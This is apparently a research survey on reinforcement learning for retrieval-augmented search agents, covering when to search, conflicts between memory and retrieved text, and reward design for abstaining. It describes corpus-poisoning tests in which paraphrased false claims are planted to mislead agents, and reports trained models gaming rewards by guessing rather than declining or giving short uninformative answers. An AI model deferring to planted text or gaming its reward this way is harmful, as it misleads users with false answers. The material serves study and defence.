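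Cheng and colleagues designed a reward that lets the model answer from memory when its memory is good enough. The reward uses two quantities estimated from the model's internal activity: b, the chance that the model can answer without searching, and d, the chance that its answer would change if the retrieved passages were removed. A correct answer without a search earns a bonus proportional to b. A correct answer after a search earns a bonus proportional to d(1 − b), less a penalty if the model searched more than once. If both bonuses have the same weight and the model searches once, searching earns more when d(1 − b) is greater than b. This means b must be below one half when the answer depends entirely on the passages (d = 1), and below one third when d is one half.

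Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with this reward and GRPO. In their main comparisons, these agents searched less than the other agents that could search, and their answers depended more on the evidence. Their accuracy was competitive. Because a model's knowledge changes as it trains, the researchers repeated the closed-book and deletion tests during training and refit both estimates to the results.

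## When memory and retrieved text disagree

A search can return a passage that contradicts what the model remembers. The passage may correct an outdated memory, or it may be false and the memory right. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes how models can err by blindly following misleading text or by relying on memory when the text is right. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, reports that models sometimes favour memory and sometimes favour coherent text.

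### Four cases

A remembered answer and a retrieved one can each be right or wrong.

| | The text is right | The text is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is right | Either source will do | The model should answer from memory |
| Memory is wrong | The model should follow the text | The model should search again or decline to answer |

*RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) counts a question as a conflict only if the model answers it correctly either from memory or with retrieved text, but not both. Training on both kinds of conflict, those where retrieval corrected a wrong answer and those where it spoiled a right one, raised accuracy by 4 to 10% over standard RAG. An outcome reward, too, can teach a model which source to trust only on conflicts, because on other questions the model earns the same reward whichever source it follows.

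When a model trains with an accurate corpus, the retrieved text is right in most conflicts with the model's memory. Suppose that of 100 training questions, only the text is right on 30 and only memory is right on five. Unless the model can tell these situations apart, the rewards favour following the text by six to one. The model also learns little from the five questions where only memory is right, because if it nearly always follows the text, it will get most GRPO groups on those questions entirely wrong.

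*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia most of these studies use is missing a significant portion of the relevant passages, which makes searches fail and distorts the training signal. So memory is sometimes a better source than the retrieved text in this training, but probably because the passages don't answer the question, and seldom because they contradict the right answer.

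In *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the mix of true and false training passages matters. They used ConFiQA, a benchmark that pairs questions with true or deliberately false passages. The model has no search tool and is given the passages in its prompt. On multi-hop questions, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B got 65.7% right with true passages and 13.5% with false ones. After GRPO training in which 99% of the passages were true, it scored 73.6% and 14.3%, so it had become better at using true passages but hardly any better at resisting false ones. Its accuracy with false passages rose to 20.0% when a quarter of the training passages were false, and to 26.9% when half were.

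### How Knowledgeable-R1 rewards memory

GRPO learned slowly even from an equal mix, partly because the model seldom answered from memory with a passage in front of it. Lin and colleagues' method, Knowledgeable-R1, supplies those answers. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The model answers 16 times from the question alone and 16 times with the passages in its prompt. Each answer earns 1 or 0 by exact match.
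2. The program compares the 16 memory answers with one another, as in ordinary GRPO. This update trains closed-book recall.
3. The program takes the same memory answers and treats them as if the model had written them with the passages in its prompt. It pools their rewards with those of the 16 answers that used the passages, and computes a global advantage for every answer against the whole pool.
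4. The answers that used the passages also get a local advantage, computed only among themselves, and the program adds it to the global one.
5. If a memory answer has a negative global advantage, the program multiplies it by a factor between 0.01 and 1, which shrinks the penalty.

Suppose a model is asked where Britney Spears was born, and the retrieved passages falsely say Jackson, Mississippi. For simplicity, it writes four answers from memory and four using the passages. Two of the memory answers are "McComb, Mississippi", which is correct, and the other two are wrong. All four answers that use the passages are "Jackson, Mississippi". Ordinary GRPO, which trains only on answers written with the passages, would learn nothing because all four are wrong. Knowledgeable-R1 pools all eight answers, giving a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct memory answers get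 an advantage of +1.73, and the answers copied from the passages get −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to answer "McComb" even when the passages say "Jackson".

Suppose the passages are true, all four answers that used them are right, and all four answers from memory are wrong. The advantages are +1 for using the passages and −1 for using memory, but the factor can shrink the −1 to −0.01. The model then learns to use true passages without learning much to avoid answering from memory. After training, no explicit setting selects between the two behaviours, so the model must choose based on the question and the passages.

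Most of the method's gain over GRPO comes from the factor in step 5. Lin and colleagues tested fixed values on the ConFiQA questions with several conflicts each, averaging accuracy over true and false passages. With the full penalty (a factor of 1), the average was 48.1%, no better than GRPO's 48.6%. With the factor fixed at 0.01 it was 56.0%, and with automatic adjustment 56.4%.

During one training run, the automatic factor fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight steps. Lin and colleagues interpret this as the model quickly recognising unreliable passages, but their formula suggests a different explanation. With equal numbers of memory answers and answers that used the passages, the formula reduces to 2P/N − 1, where P is the sum of the memory answers' positive advantages and N is the absolute value of the sum of their negative advantages. The factor therefore reaches its floor, where it protects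 memory most, when memory answers do much worse than answers that used the passages.

### What resisting false passages gains and costs

The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, with equal numbers of true and false passages in training. "No passages" and "Passages added" refer to the untrained model.

| ConFiQA questions | No passages | Passages added | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
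| False passages, multi-hop | 25.9% | 13.5% | 26.9% | 43.9% |
| False passages, several conflicts | 25.8% | 8.1% | 19.7% | 37.3% |
| False passages, single-hop | 32.3% | 11.3% | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| True passages, multi-hop | 27.7% | 65.7% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| True passages, several conflicts | 24.7% | 66.4% | 77.4% | 75.5% |
| True passages, single-hop | 31.7% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 80.9% |

When given false passages, Knowledgeable-R1 scored an average of 12.7 points higher than GRPO. The paper's headline gain of 22.89 points covers only questions the model could answer without passages. On single-hop questions the gain was 3.4 points, and the trained model still did worse with false passages than the untrained model did without any passages.

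Splitting the questions with several conflicts into the four cases shows where the method helped:

| Memory | Text | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5% | 79.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4% | 22.6% |

Most of the gain came on questions where memory was right and the text was wrong, as it should. But accuracy also doubled where both were wrong, which falling back on memory cannot explain. Training in closed-book recall probably explains some of this increase, since the model's score without any passages rose from 25.9% to 36.7% on the multi-hop questions paired with false passages. It scored 43.9% with those passages in its prompt, so it was getting something useful from them. They may contain some true facts, or the model may have learned how the benchmark constructs its false ones.

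When the retrieved text is accurate, Knowledgeable-R1 does no worse than the untrained model, as Lin and colleagues state, but GRPO often did better than Knowledgeable-R1. With true passages, the 7B Knowledgeable-R1 model trailed GRPO by about two points on two of the three question types, and the 3B model trailed on all three, by 4.8, 10.8 and 1.4 points. Doubling the weight on answers that use the passages raised the 7B score on questions with several conflicts from 75.5% to 78.0% with true passages, but lowered it from 37.3% to 32.7% with false ones.

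The method also needs false passages in its training data. Lin and colleagues argue that it learns a genuine rule for when to distrust text, because it still beat GRPO when only 1% of the training passages were false. But the margin was three points (17.3% against 14.3%), compared with 17 points for the equal mix, so most of its advantage depends on how often false passages appear in training.

In *ReCon*, another team (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) retested Knowledgeable-R1 and found smaller gains and a further drawback. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of passages that contradict the model's memory and passages that contradict one another. Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by 2.5 to 7.5 points of F1 when the passages contradicted memory. It trailed GRPO by 3.6 to 6.7 points when they contradicted one another, presumably because one of the passages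 is then right and a model that falls back on memory ignores it.

Ma and colleagues explain that training on a mixture can favour one kind of conflict because questions the model always gets wrong add nothing to GRPO's updates. The kind with more questions that the model gets right only some of the time therefore dominates training. Training on one kind and then the other did not solve this, because the 7B model ended up better at whichever kind came last. Their method compares the average size of the advantages for the two kinds and, when the gap is large, has the model make extra attempts at failed questions of the weaker kind. At 7B it scored 82.0 on disagreements among passages and 83.0 on conflicts with memory, against 78.4 and 74.2 for GRPO.

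### When the same false claim appears many times

In Lin and colleagues' tests, which supplied the passages in the prompt, raising the number of misleading passages from one to eight lowered Knowledgeable-R1's accuracy only from 43.9% to 40.1%. False passages do more damage to a search agent because they also change what it reads next.

In one example from *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) asked Search-R1 when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887. The researchers added eight passages to the corpus, all paraphrasing the claim that Hearst did so in 1890, and left the Wikipedia articles in place. Search-R1 searched once for Flannery, retrieved three of the added passages, and answered 1890.

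They built 1,114 such tests from HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions, using Search-R1's corpus and retriever and allowing at most four searches. For each question they identified the primary source, the passage that states the answer. A language model wrote a short unsupported claim with a plausible false answer and paraphrased it. Another version of each test used identical wording with the true answer, so that agents could not recognize the false claims by their style. The researchers then measured deference, the share of questions an agent had answered correctly on the unaltered corpus but now answered with the false claim.

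Search-R1 and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that had not been trained to search gave up 29 to 48% of their right answers when shown one false passage, and 58 to 66% when shown eight. Model size made little difference. With eight false passages, the 7B Qwen2.5 model gave up 61% of its right answers and the 32B model 63%. Search-R1, which was trained from the 7B model, gave up the most, at 66%.

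Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies deference, but their evidence is mixed. On the unaltered corpus, the untrained model answered only about 200 questions correctly and Search-R1 about 300, so a five-point gap is roughly one standard error. The gap is wider in their main comparison, 69.1% to 58.8%. When they trained models themselves with an exact-match reward, deference rose from 62.5% to 71.5% in a 3B model but fell from 70.0% to 66.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Two other published agents, R1-Searcher and AutoRefine, were within about three points of the untrained 7B model. Training on outcomes clearly doesn't remove the deference, and it may increase it somewhat.

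### Why agents stop too early

Eight copies of a true claim raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight copies of a false one lowered it to 5–9%. Both the true and the false copies reduced Search-R1's searches from 2.49 per question to about 1.9. The agent stopped searching when a passage stated an answer, whether or not the answer was true. When the corpus is accurate, stopping at that point usually earns the exact-match reward.

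Yang and colleagues then separated rollouts that retrieved the primary source from those that did not. The table covers questions that each 7B agent answered correctly on the unaltered corpus.

| | Untrained | Exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the source, one false passage | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| Reached the source, eight false passages | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Deference after reaching the source, one false passage | 39.2% | 27.0% |
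| Deference after reaching the source, eight false passages | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Deference without the source, eight false passages | 69.7% | 81.9% |

Once the source was in the context, eight false passages were about as persuasive as one. Repetition misled agents by filling the top search results, so they stopped searching before they found the source. But the agents chose their own searches, so the rollouts that found the source may have involved easier questions.

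A test with forced searches supports the explanation. With eight false passages in the corpus, the researchers made Search-R1 search at least three times, and the share of questions on which it reached the source rose from 14.0% to 29.5%. According to the table, reaching the source lowers deference by 40 to 50 percentage points, so this increase should have cut deference by six to eight points. Deference fell by about nine points, from 64.4% to 55.5%.

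Forced searches helped so little because the agent often used them badly. For example, Phil Hanseroth wrote "The Story", a song Brandi Carlile performed, but when Search-R1 was asked who wrote it, the false passages named his twin, Tim. Search-R1 made a second search without being forced to, for Tim Hanseroth, read that he writes songs for Carlile, and took this as confirmation. *FALCA* (2026) describes the same habit in agents that research long questions. They accept plausible but weakly supported candidates and carry them forward. *FALCA* adds a second agent that searches for evidence against each candidate before the first agent builds on it.

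### Teaching an agent to look for the source

EchoSpec, the training method that Yang and colleagues propose, changes how agents search. It begins with demonstrations because untrained agents rarely keep searching after retrieving the false passages, so reinforcement learning has little of that behaviour to strengthen.

The demonstrations come from a 32B model that answers training questions on corpora the researchers have altered, mostly by adding false claims. Its prompt includes a hint that names the chain of articles leading to the source. The researchers keep a rollout only if it reaches the source, gives the right answer, never mentions the hint, and looks up only articles that appeared in the question or an earlier passage. When they have deleted the source, the right response is to decline to answer after at least three searches. They then remove the hint from the prompts and fine-tune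 the smaller model on the 3,582 rollouts that pass.

The model then trains with reinforcement learning for 200 steps on altered corpora. A right answer earns a reward of 1 if the model retrieved the source and 0.25 if it did not. The model also gets a bonus for finding the source and the articles leading to it, whatever it answers. A small penalty for wrong answers mainly teaches the model when to decline. The search tool leaves out passages the model has already seen.

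The table gives results for 7B agents over all 1,114 questions. The EchoSpec figures are averages of three runs.

| Agent | Deference, one false passage | Deference, eight | Reached source, eight | Accuracy, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Exact-match reward | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| Search-R1 | 46.0% | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| EchoSpec, demonstrations only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
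| EchoSpec, both stages | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |

EchoSpec halved the untrained model's deference and tripled its accuracy. It still missed the source on three questions in four, and its 16.7% accuracy was well below the 27.3% it scored on the unaltered corpus. Some of the fall in deference must come from declining to answer, which the training also encourages.

The demonstrations affected deference most. Reinforcement learning without them left deference at 69.4%. When the 7B model produced its own demonstrations instead of using the 32B model's, deference was 51.5%. Removing either the search bonus or the lower reward for answers without the source did not clearly change deference.

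The agent resisted false passages better when they were written by Qwen3-32B, the model that also wrote its training claims. It deferred to those passages on 19.0% of questions, compared with 38.8% when Phi-4 wrote them. Its resistance carried over to two search engines not used in training, where it deferred on 29.4% and 25.1% of questions.

TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of similar passages from the search results, needed no training and cut the untrained model's deference to 22.8% when the results included eight false passages. But it also discards true claims that appear many times. In one set of tests with eight copies of a true claim, it lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 51.7% to 25.1%.

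Knowledgeable-R1 and EchoSpec train models to respond in opposite ways to some very similar inputs. In a few of EchoSpec's training corpora, the researchers edit the source to state a different answer and reward the model for giving that answer. In Knowledgeable-R1, Lin and colleagues reward the model for rejecting a false passage in favour of memory. A false passage and an up-to-date one can look the same to a model whose memory contradicts both, so the model has to learn from the training data which kind to expect. Lin and colleagues recognise this problem, citing the case of a country that has changed its capital, and therefore give extra weight to answers that use the passages.

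### Answers that contradict the text

*ConvMem* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model called MemAgent keeps to its memory even when the text is right. MemAgent reads a long document in pieces and rewrites a short set of notes after each one. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on HotpotQA questions. It has no search tool, but like a search agent it must answer from text it has read.

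One question asked which filmmaker was known for animation, Lev Yilmaz or Pamela B. Green. The document had "Lev Yilmaz", but MemAgent answered "Levni Yilmaz", which matched the dataset's reference answer. Zhang and colleagues treat the reference as a typing error that the model had memorised. The answer probably did come from the model's weights, but Levni is his full first name, so the model may have known the correct name rather than memorised an error.

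The other example is weaker evidence that trained models answer from memory. The question was which other writers Ellie Goulding worked with on her album *Delirium*, and the document described two of its songs, which had different writers. Models trained with reinforcement learning named the three writers of the lead single, which matched the reference, while untrained models tended to add the writers of the other song. All the names were in the document, so the trained models could have read the answer there. Exact-match training favours short answers, which could also explain why they left out the other song's writers.

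These single cases cannot show how often the failure happens. The scores offer broader but indirect evidence. Averaged over six document lengths, MemAgent's EM was 56.5% on HotpotQA, against 43.5% for a version without reinforcement learning. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was not in its training data, the scores were 47.4% and 42.8%. Zhang and colleagues call this a collapse on unfamiliar data, though MemAgent still scored higher there. The larger gain on HotpotQA could come from memorised facts or from learning the wording of that dataset's answers.

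## Why exact-match training discourages saying "I don't know"

If a search finds nothing useful and the model has no answer in memory, it should decline to answer. An exact-match (EM) reward gives 0 for that, the same as for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, so guessing is better than declining even when p is one in a thousand. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same argument about benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong.

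Charging for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering then earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

which is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The last column of the table applies the formula to a question that the model has a 20% chance of getting right.

| Penalty λ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average reward for answering at 20% |
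|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.20 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | +0.12 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | −0.20 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 |

This threshold is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. A threshold of t requires a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t), so a designer who wants answers only above 75% confidence needs a penalty of 3, and one who wants them only above 90% needs a penalty of 9.

Under GRPO, an exact-match reward never favours an abstention over a wrong answer, because both get the same advantage. The usual training sets also contain only answerable questions, so abstaining is never the correct response during training.

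### What exact-match training did to abstention

Yang and colleagues tested this with the altered corpora they built to study repeated false claims. For each question, they removed the passages that stated the answer, then probed the retriever for up to four rounds to check that none remained. They dropped any question whose answer could still be retrieved. The prompt told the model that it could abstain. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of training with the Search-R1 recipe, that figure fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the random seed.

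The 47% figure overstates what the model lost. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so much of what training removed was a general tendency to decline that depended only weakly on the evidence. Still, a model that abstains on 3% of unanswerable questions is guessing on the other 97%.

The published Search-R1 agent lost less of its tendency to abstain. Given a prompt that allowed abstention, it declined 36.6% of the questions with deleted evidence and 30.2% of those with intact evidence, while the untrained 7B model declined 49.2% of the questions with deleted evidence. On the seven standard question sets, Search-R1 abstained 5 to 15 points less often than the untrained model. The loss was probably milder because Search-R1's training prompt never mentions abstention, so the model rarely abstained during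 training and the reward had few abstentions to discourage. With that prompt, it abstained on only 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence.

One of the deleted facts was Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname. Search-R1 sent nearly the same query three times, then gave a hedged answer rather than abstaining. The model that Yang and colleagues trained on exact match made up a nickname.

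The same loss occurs without a search tool and under PPO. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on competition mathematics and told them after every problem to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after it.

### Why ordinary GRPO cancels the penalty

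GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the size of a penalty meant to discourage wrong guesses has no effect in groups with no correct answer, where the penalty matters most. Suppose that one of five rollouts abstains and four guess wrongly, with a penalty of λ for each wrong answer. The rewards are 0 and four times −λ, with a mean of −0.8λ and a standard deviation of 0.4λ, so λ cancels when the rewards are normalized.

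| Penalty λ | Abstention, after division | Each wrong answer, after division | Abstention, centred only | Each wrong answer, centred only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2 | −0.5 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | +2 | −0.5 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| 1 | +2 | −0.5 | +0.80 | −0.20 |

Yang and colleagues prove the general case. If k of G rollouts abstain and the rest are wrong, each abstention gets +√((G − k)/k) and each wrong answer gets −√(k/(G − k)), regardless of the size of the penalty.

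Groups in which every answer is wrong can outweigh the ones that contain right answers. On the question with a 20% chance of success and a penalty of 0.1, answering is worth 0.12 on average, so the model should answer. If four rollouts answer and one abstains, all four answers are wrong 41% of the time, and the abstention then gets an advantage of +2. Exactly one answer is right another 41% of the time, and the abstention's advantage is then only −0.32. Averaged over all outcomes, its advantage is +0.55, so training makes the model abstain more on a question it should answer.

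The chance of success at which answering breaks even is therefore far above the intended 9.1%, and it rises as the model abstains more:

| Rollouts that abstain, out of five | Break-even chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 50% |

The more the model abstains, the more confident it has to be before training favours answering. When Yang and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with a penalty of 0.1, the model was abstaining on 61 to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. *KARL* (2026), which trains models to abstain on short factual questions, also finds that a model learns about abstaining mostly from groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions.

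The 50% in the last row holds for every penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* proves that when a group contains at most one answer, normalisation replaces the chosen penalty with an effective penalty of 1. This can also make a model too willing to answer. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to encourage answers only above 82% confidence, but with normalisation, training encourages any answer above 50%. *TruthRL* (2025) reports good results from GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, where the substitution does no harm because the penalty is already 1.

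### Centring without dividing

To fix this, Yang and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but leave out the division. An abstention's advantage then grows in proportion to λ, as the last two columns of the first table above show. For the question with a 20% chance of success, the abstention's average advantage becomes −0.10, and the model learns to answer.

They trained agents this way with penalties of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The training data included questions with deleted evidence, on which abstaining earned a reward of 1, so the model had a reason to abstain even without a penalty. As the penalty increased, abstention on questions with deleted evidence rose from 31.3% to 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%. Accuracy on the unaltered corpus fell from 24.7% to as low as 20.9%.

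The full EchoSpec method uses a penalty of 0.1 and adds the demonstrations and search bonus. Its 7B agent abstained on 37.6% of questions whose evidence had been deleted and 27.8% of those with intact evidence. That gap of about 10 points is no larger than the one Yang and colleagues measured in models without this training, so the agent did not become much better at noticing missing evidence. The Llama-3.1-8B version did improve, abstaining on 52.5% of questions with deleted evidence and 25.0% of those with intact evidence, but that result comes from a single run.

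On the seven standard sets, EchoSpec's 7B agent answered 74% of the questions, and 47.1% of its answers were right. Search-R1 answered nearly everything, and 38.4% of its answers were right. Search-R1 correctly answered 22% of the questions that EchoSpec declined. Declining them is roughly consistent with EchoSpec's reward, even though 22% is above the 9.1% chance of being right at which answering normally becomes worthwhile. EchoSpec gives a reward of only 0.25 for a right answer when the agent hasn't retrieved the source, which raises that threshold to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or 29%.

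Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the threshold under centred GRPO on school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 70% of the problems right when it answered, so by Chow's rule it should keep answering as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, the model still kept answering in one run. They explain such cases by the model's improvement during training, which raises the threshold. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up declining nearly every problem in both runs.

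A perfect reasoner facing a penalty of 9 would still answer the problems it was more than 90% sure of. The collapse suggests that the model learned one decision for the whole set instead of learning to separate easy problems from hard ones. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* examines this failure by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The training method centres rewards without rescaling them. Within ten steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, though it was still right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer them. When the reward signal from the hard questions was switched off, the probability stayed at 1.000, so that signal had caused the drop.

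*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes an alternative to a fixed penalty: the model answers every question in training and also reports its confidence, with a reward for accurate confidence. A threshold then decides which answers to show the user. With this design, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The design would also let the threshold change without retraining, whereas the paper points out that a fixed penalty gives each trained model a single threshold. However, a separate component read the confidence from the model's internal activity, and nobody has shown that the design works for a search agent.

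### Training on questions that have no answer

Shi and colleagues kept the reward at 0 or 1 and changed the questions. They had a language model, o3-mini, rewrite competition problems to make them unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key number. The model being trained earned 1 for answering an ordinary problem correctly or for saying "I don't know" to an altered one. In a hand-checked sample, about 87% of the altered problems were unanswerable as intended.

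Replacing 10% of the training problems in this way raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems from 8% to 85%. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. Across four models and five answerable test sets, most accuracy losses were 5 points or less, and the largest was 10 points on a set of only 40 problems. When 50% of the training problems were replaced, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

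With 10% of the training problems replaced, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so it may instead have learned to refuse unfamiliar kinds of question.

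The method transfers poorly to search agents. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added unanswerable questions when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer multi-hop questions from Wikipedia. The table shows the agents' results on three ordinary multi-hop sets, whose questions have answers.

| Share of unanswerable training questions | Accuracy, from scratch | Declined, from scratch | Accuracy, after demonstrations | Declined, after demonstrations |
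|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 1.8% |

An agent trained from scratch soon declined to answer too often, while one that had first learned from 5,000 successful rollouts hardly ever declined. Those rollouts all ended in answers, so the second agent probably almost never abstained in training. If every rollout guesses on an unanswerable question, they all get a reward of 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

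### Paying more for declining harder questions

Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed reward for abstaining, with 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. A reward of 0.05 should lead a model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 5%, but when they trained from scratch, the agent declined 99.9% of questions and got none right. Their training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so in a group with no right answer, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining has the same effect as one of 0.9. The size of a penalty makes no difference in such a group for the same reason.

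Their own method, AWA-RL, sets the payment separately for each question:

1. An agent trained without abstention attempts every training question, which gives an estimate p of its chance of success. Estimates below 0.05 count as 0.05.
2. The payment for abstaining starts at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. A lower γ makes abstaining less attractive.
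3. During training, the program compares how often the model abstains with how often these estimates say it should. It lowers the payment if the model abstains too much and raises it if too little.

When γ is 0.2, abstaining on a question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives a reward of 0.13, so the model should answer. When the chance is 5%, abstaining gives a reward of 0.45, so the model should abstain. Answering and abstaining give the same expected reward when the chance is about 25%.

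In groups with no right answer, normalisation still removes the effect of the size of the reward for abstaining. But the third step can make that reward negative, and normalisation doesn't undo a change of sign. An abstention then scores below a wrong answer, which may be what stops the model from declining every question. *TIAR* (2026), another method for teaching abstention, identifies a further weakness in tying this reward to difficulty. On a hard question, a large reward for abstaining raises the group's average reward, which shrinks the advantage of a rare right answer. In the paper's test, this lowered accuracy by 0.76% compared with fixed rewards.

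At γ = 0.2, the agent that started from demonstrations declined to answer 19.2% of questions. Its precision rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, but its accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave similar precision, 64.9%, but lowered accuracy to 48.8%.

Yang and colleagues could not reproduce this behaviour with the published AWA-RL agent. It declined none of the deleted questions in the half of their test they examined closely, and about 1% or fewer of the standard ones. On 60% of those deleted questions, it tried to run a fifth search when the limit was four. AWA-RL had trained with up to 20 turns, so the limit may have stopped it before it would have declined. But with a limit of eight searches, it still declined only about 0.5% of deleted questions. The published weights might also have been trained with a different γ.

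### Checking closed-book answers against the web

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used retrieved text only to grade answers. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO on ordinary user requests that call for facts. The model answers without retrieved text, and a second model compares the response with web pages collected beforehand. The reward is 1 if nothing in the response contradicts the pages and 0 otherwise.

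"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. The reward alone therefore favours abstaining whenever the model has any doubt. The KL penalty counters this by keeping the model close to its original behaviour, and the researchers also stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. When they weakened the KL penalty, the model learned to give short, uninformative responses.

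The trained 8B model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and its precision rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it declined 27.5%, and its precision rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. When prompted for a best guess, it was about as accurate on both sets as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers it withheld. The abstract of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers, but these are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

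### The price of declining

Every remedy lowers coverage, the share of questions that a model answers. The table shows how many right answers each remedy lost and how many wrong answers it avoided per 100 questions, relative to its comparison model. The last column is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. A remedy scores better than its comparison model when the penalty λ is above this ratio.

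| Method and comparison | Declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Worthwhile if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoSpec 7B, against Search-R1 | 26 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 0.16 |
| 20% unanswerable questions, search agent from scratch | 29 | 4.7 | 24.1 | 0.20 |
| 30% unanswerable questions, search agent from scratch | 52 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 0.48 |
| Fixed payment of 0.2, after demonstrations | 24 | 6.4 | 16.3 | 0.39 |
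| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2, after demonstrations | 19 | 2.3 | 15.7 | 0.15 |
| Retrieval-checked reward, PopQA | 55 | 2.4 | 44.4 | 0.05 |
| Retrieval-checked reward, GPQA | 28 | 4.6 | 21.7 | 0.21 |

The rows use different questions and graders, and EchoSpec also changes how its agent searches, so small differences between them mean little. The PopQA figure looks best partly because the untrained model answered only about 20% of questions correctly. Declining questions at random would be worthwhile on PopQA at a penalty of 0.29, but on GPQA only at a penalty of nearly 1.

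## What training does to the model's own knowledge

Training can raise a model's closed-book score by teaching it to write answers in the form the scorer accepts, by making it better at recalling facts it has already encoded, or by adding new facts to its weights. Suppose three models get no credit for Britney Spears's birthplace before training and full credit afterwards. The first used to answer "She was born in McComb, Mississippi", which is true but fails exact match, and has learned to leave out the first four words. The second usually answered "Houston" but gave the right answer in a few attempts out of a hundred, and now gives it every time. The third had never encountered the fact and learned it during training. All three scores rise by the same amount, although only the third model gained new knowledge.

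### How much of the gain is formatting

When Jin and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B without a search tool, its average EM rose from 0.181 to 0.271, a gain of 9 points. The base model reached 0.276 after the same training, but that score should not be compared with 0.181, which is the instruction-tuned model's starting score. Their results table also includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference answers.

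| Dataset | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.134 | 0.318 | 0.270 |
| TriviaQA | 0.408 | 0.354 | 0.537 |
| PopQA | 0.140 | 0.121 | 0.199 |
| HotpotQA | 0.183 | 0.217 | 0.237 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.292 |
| MuSiQue | 0.031 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
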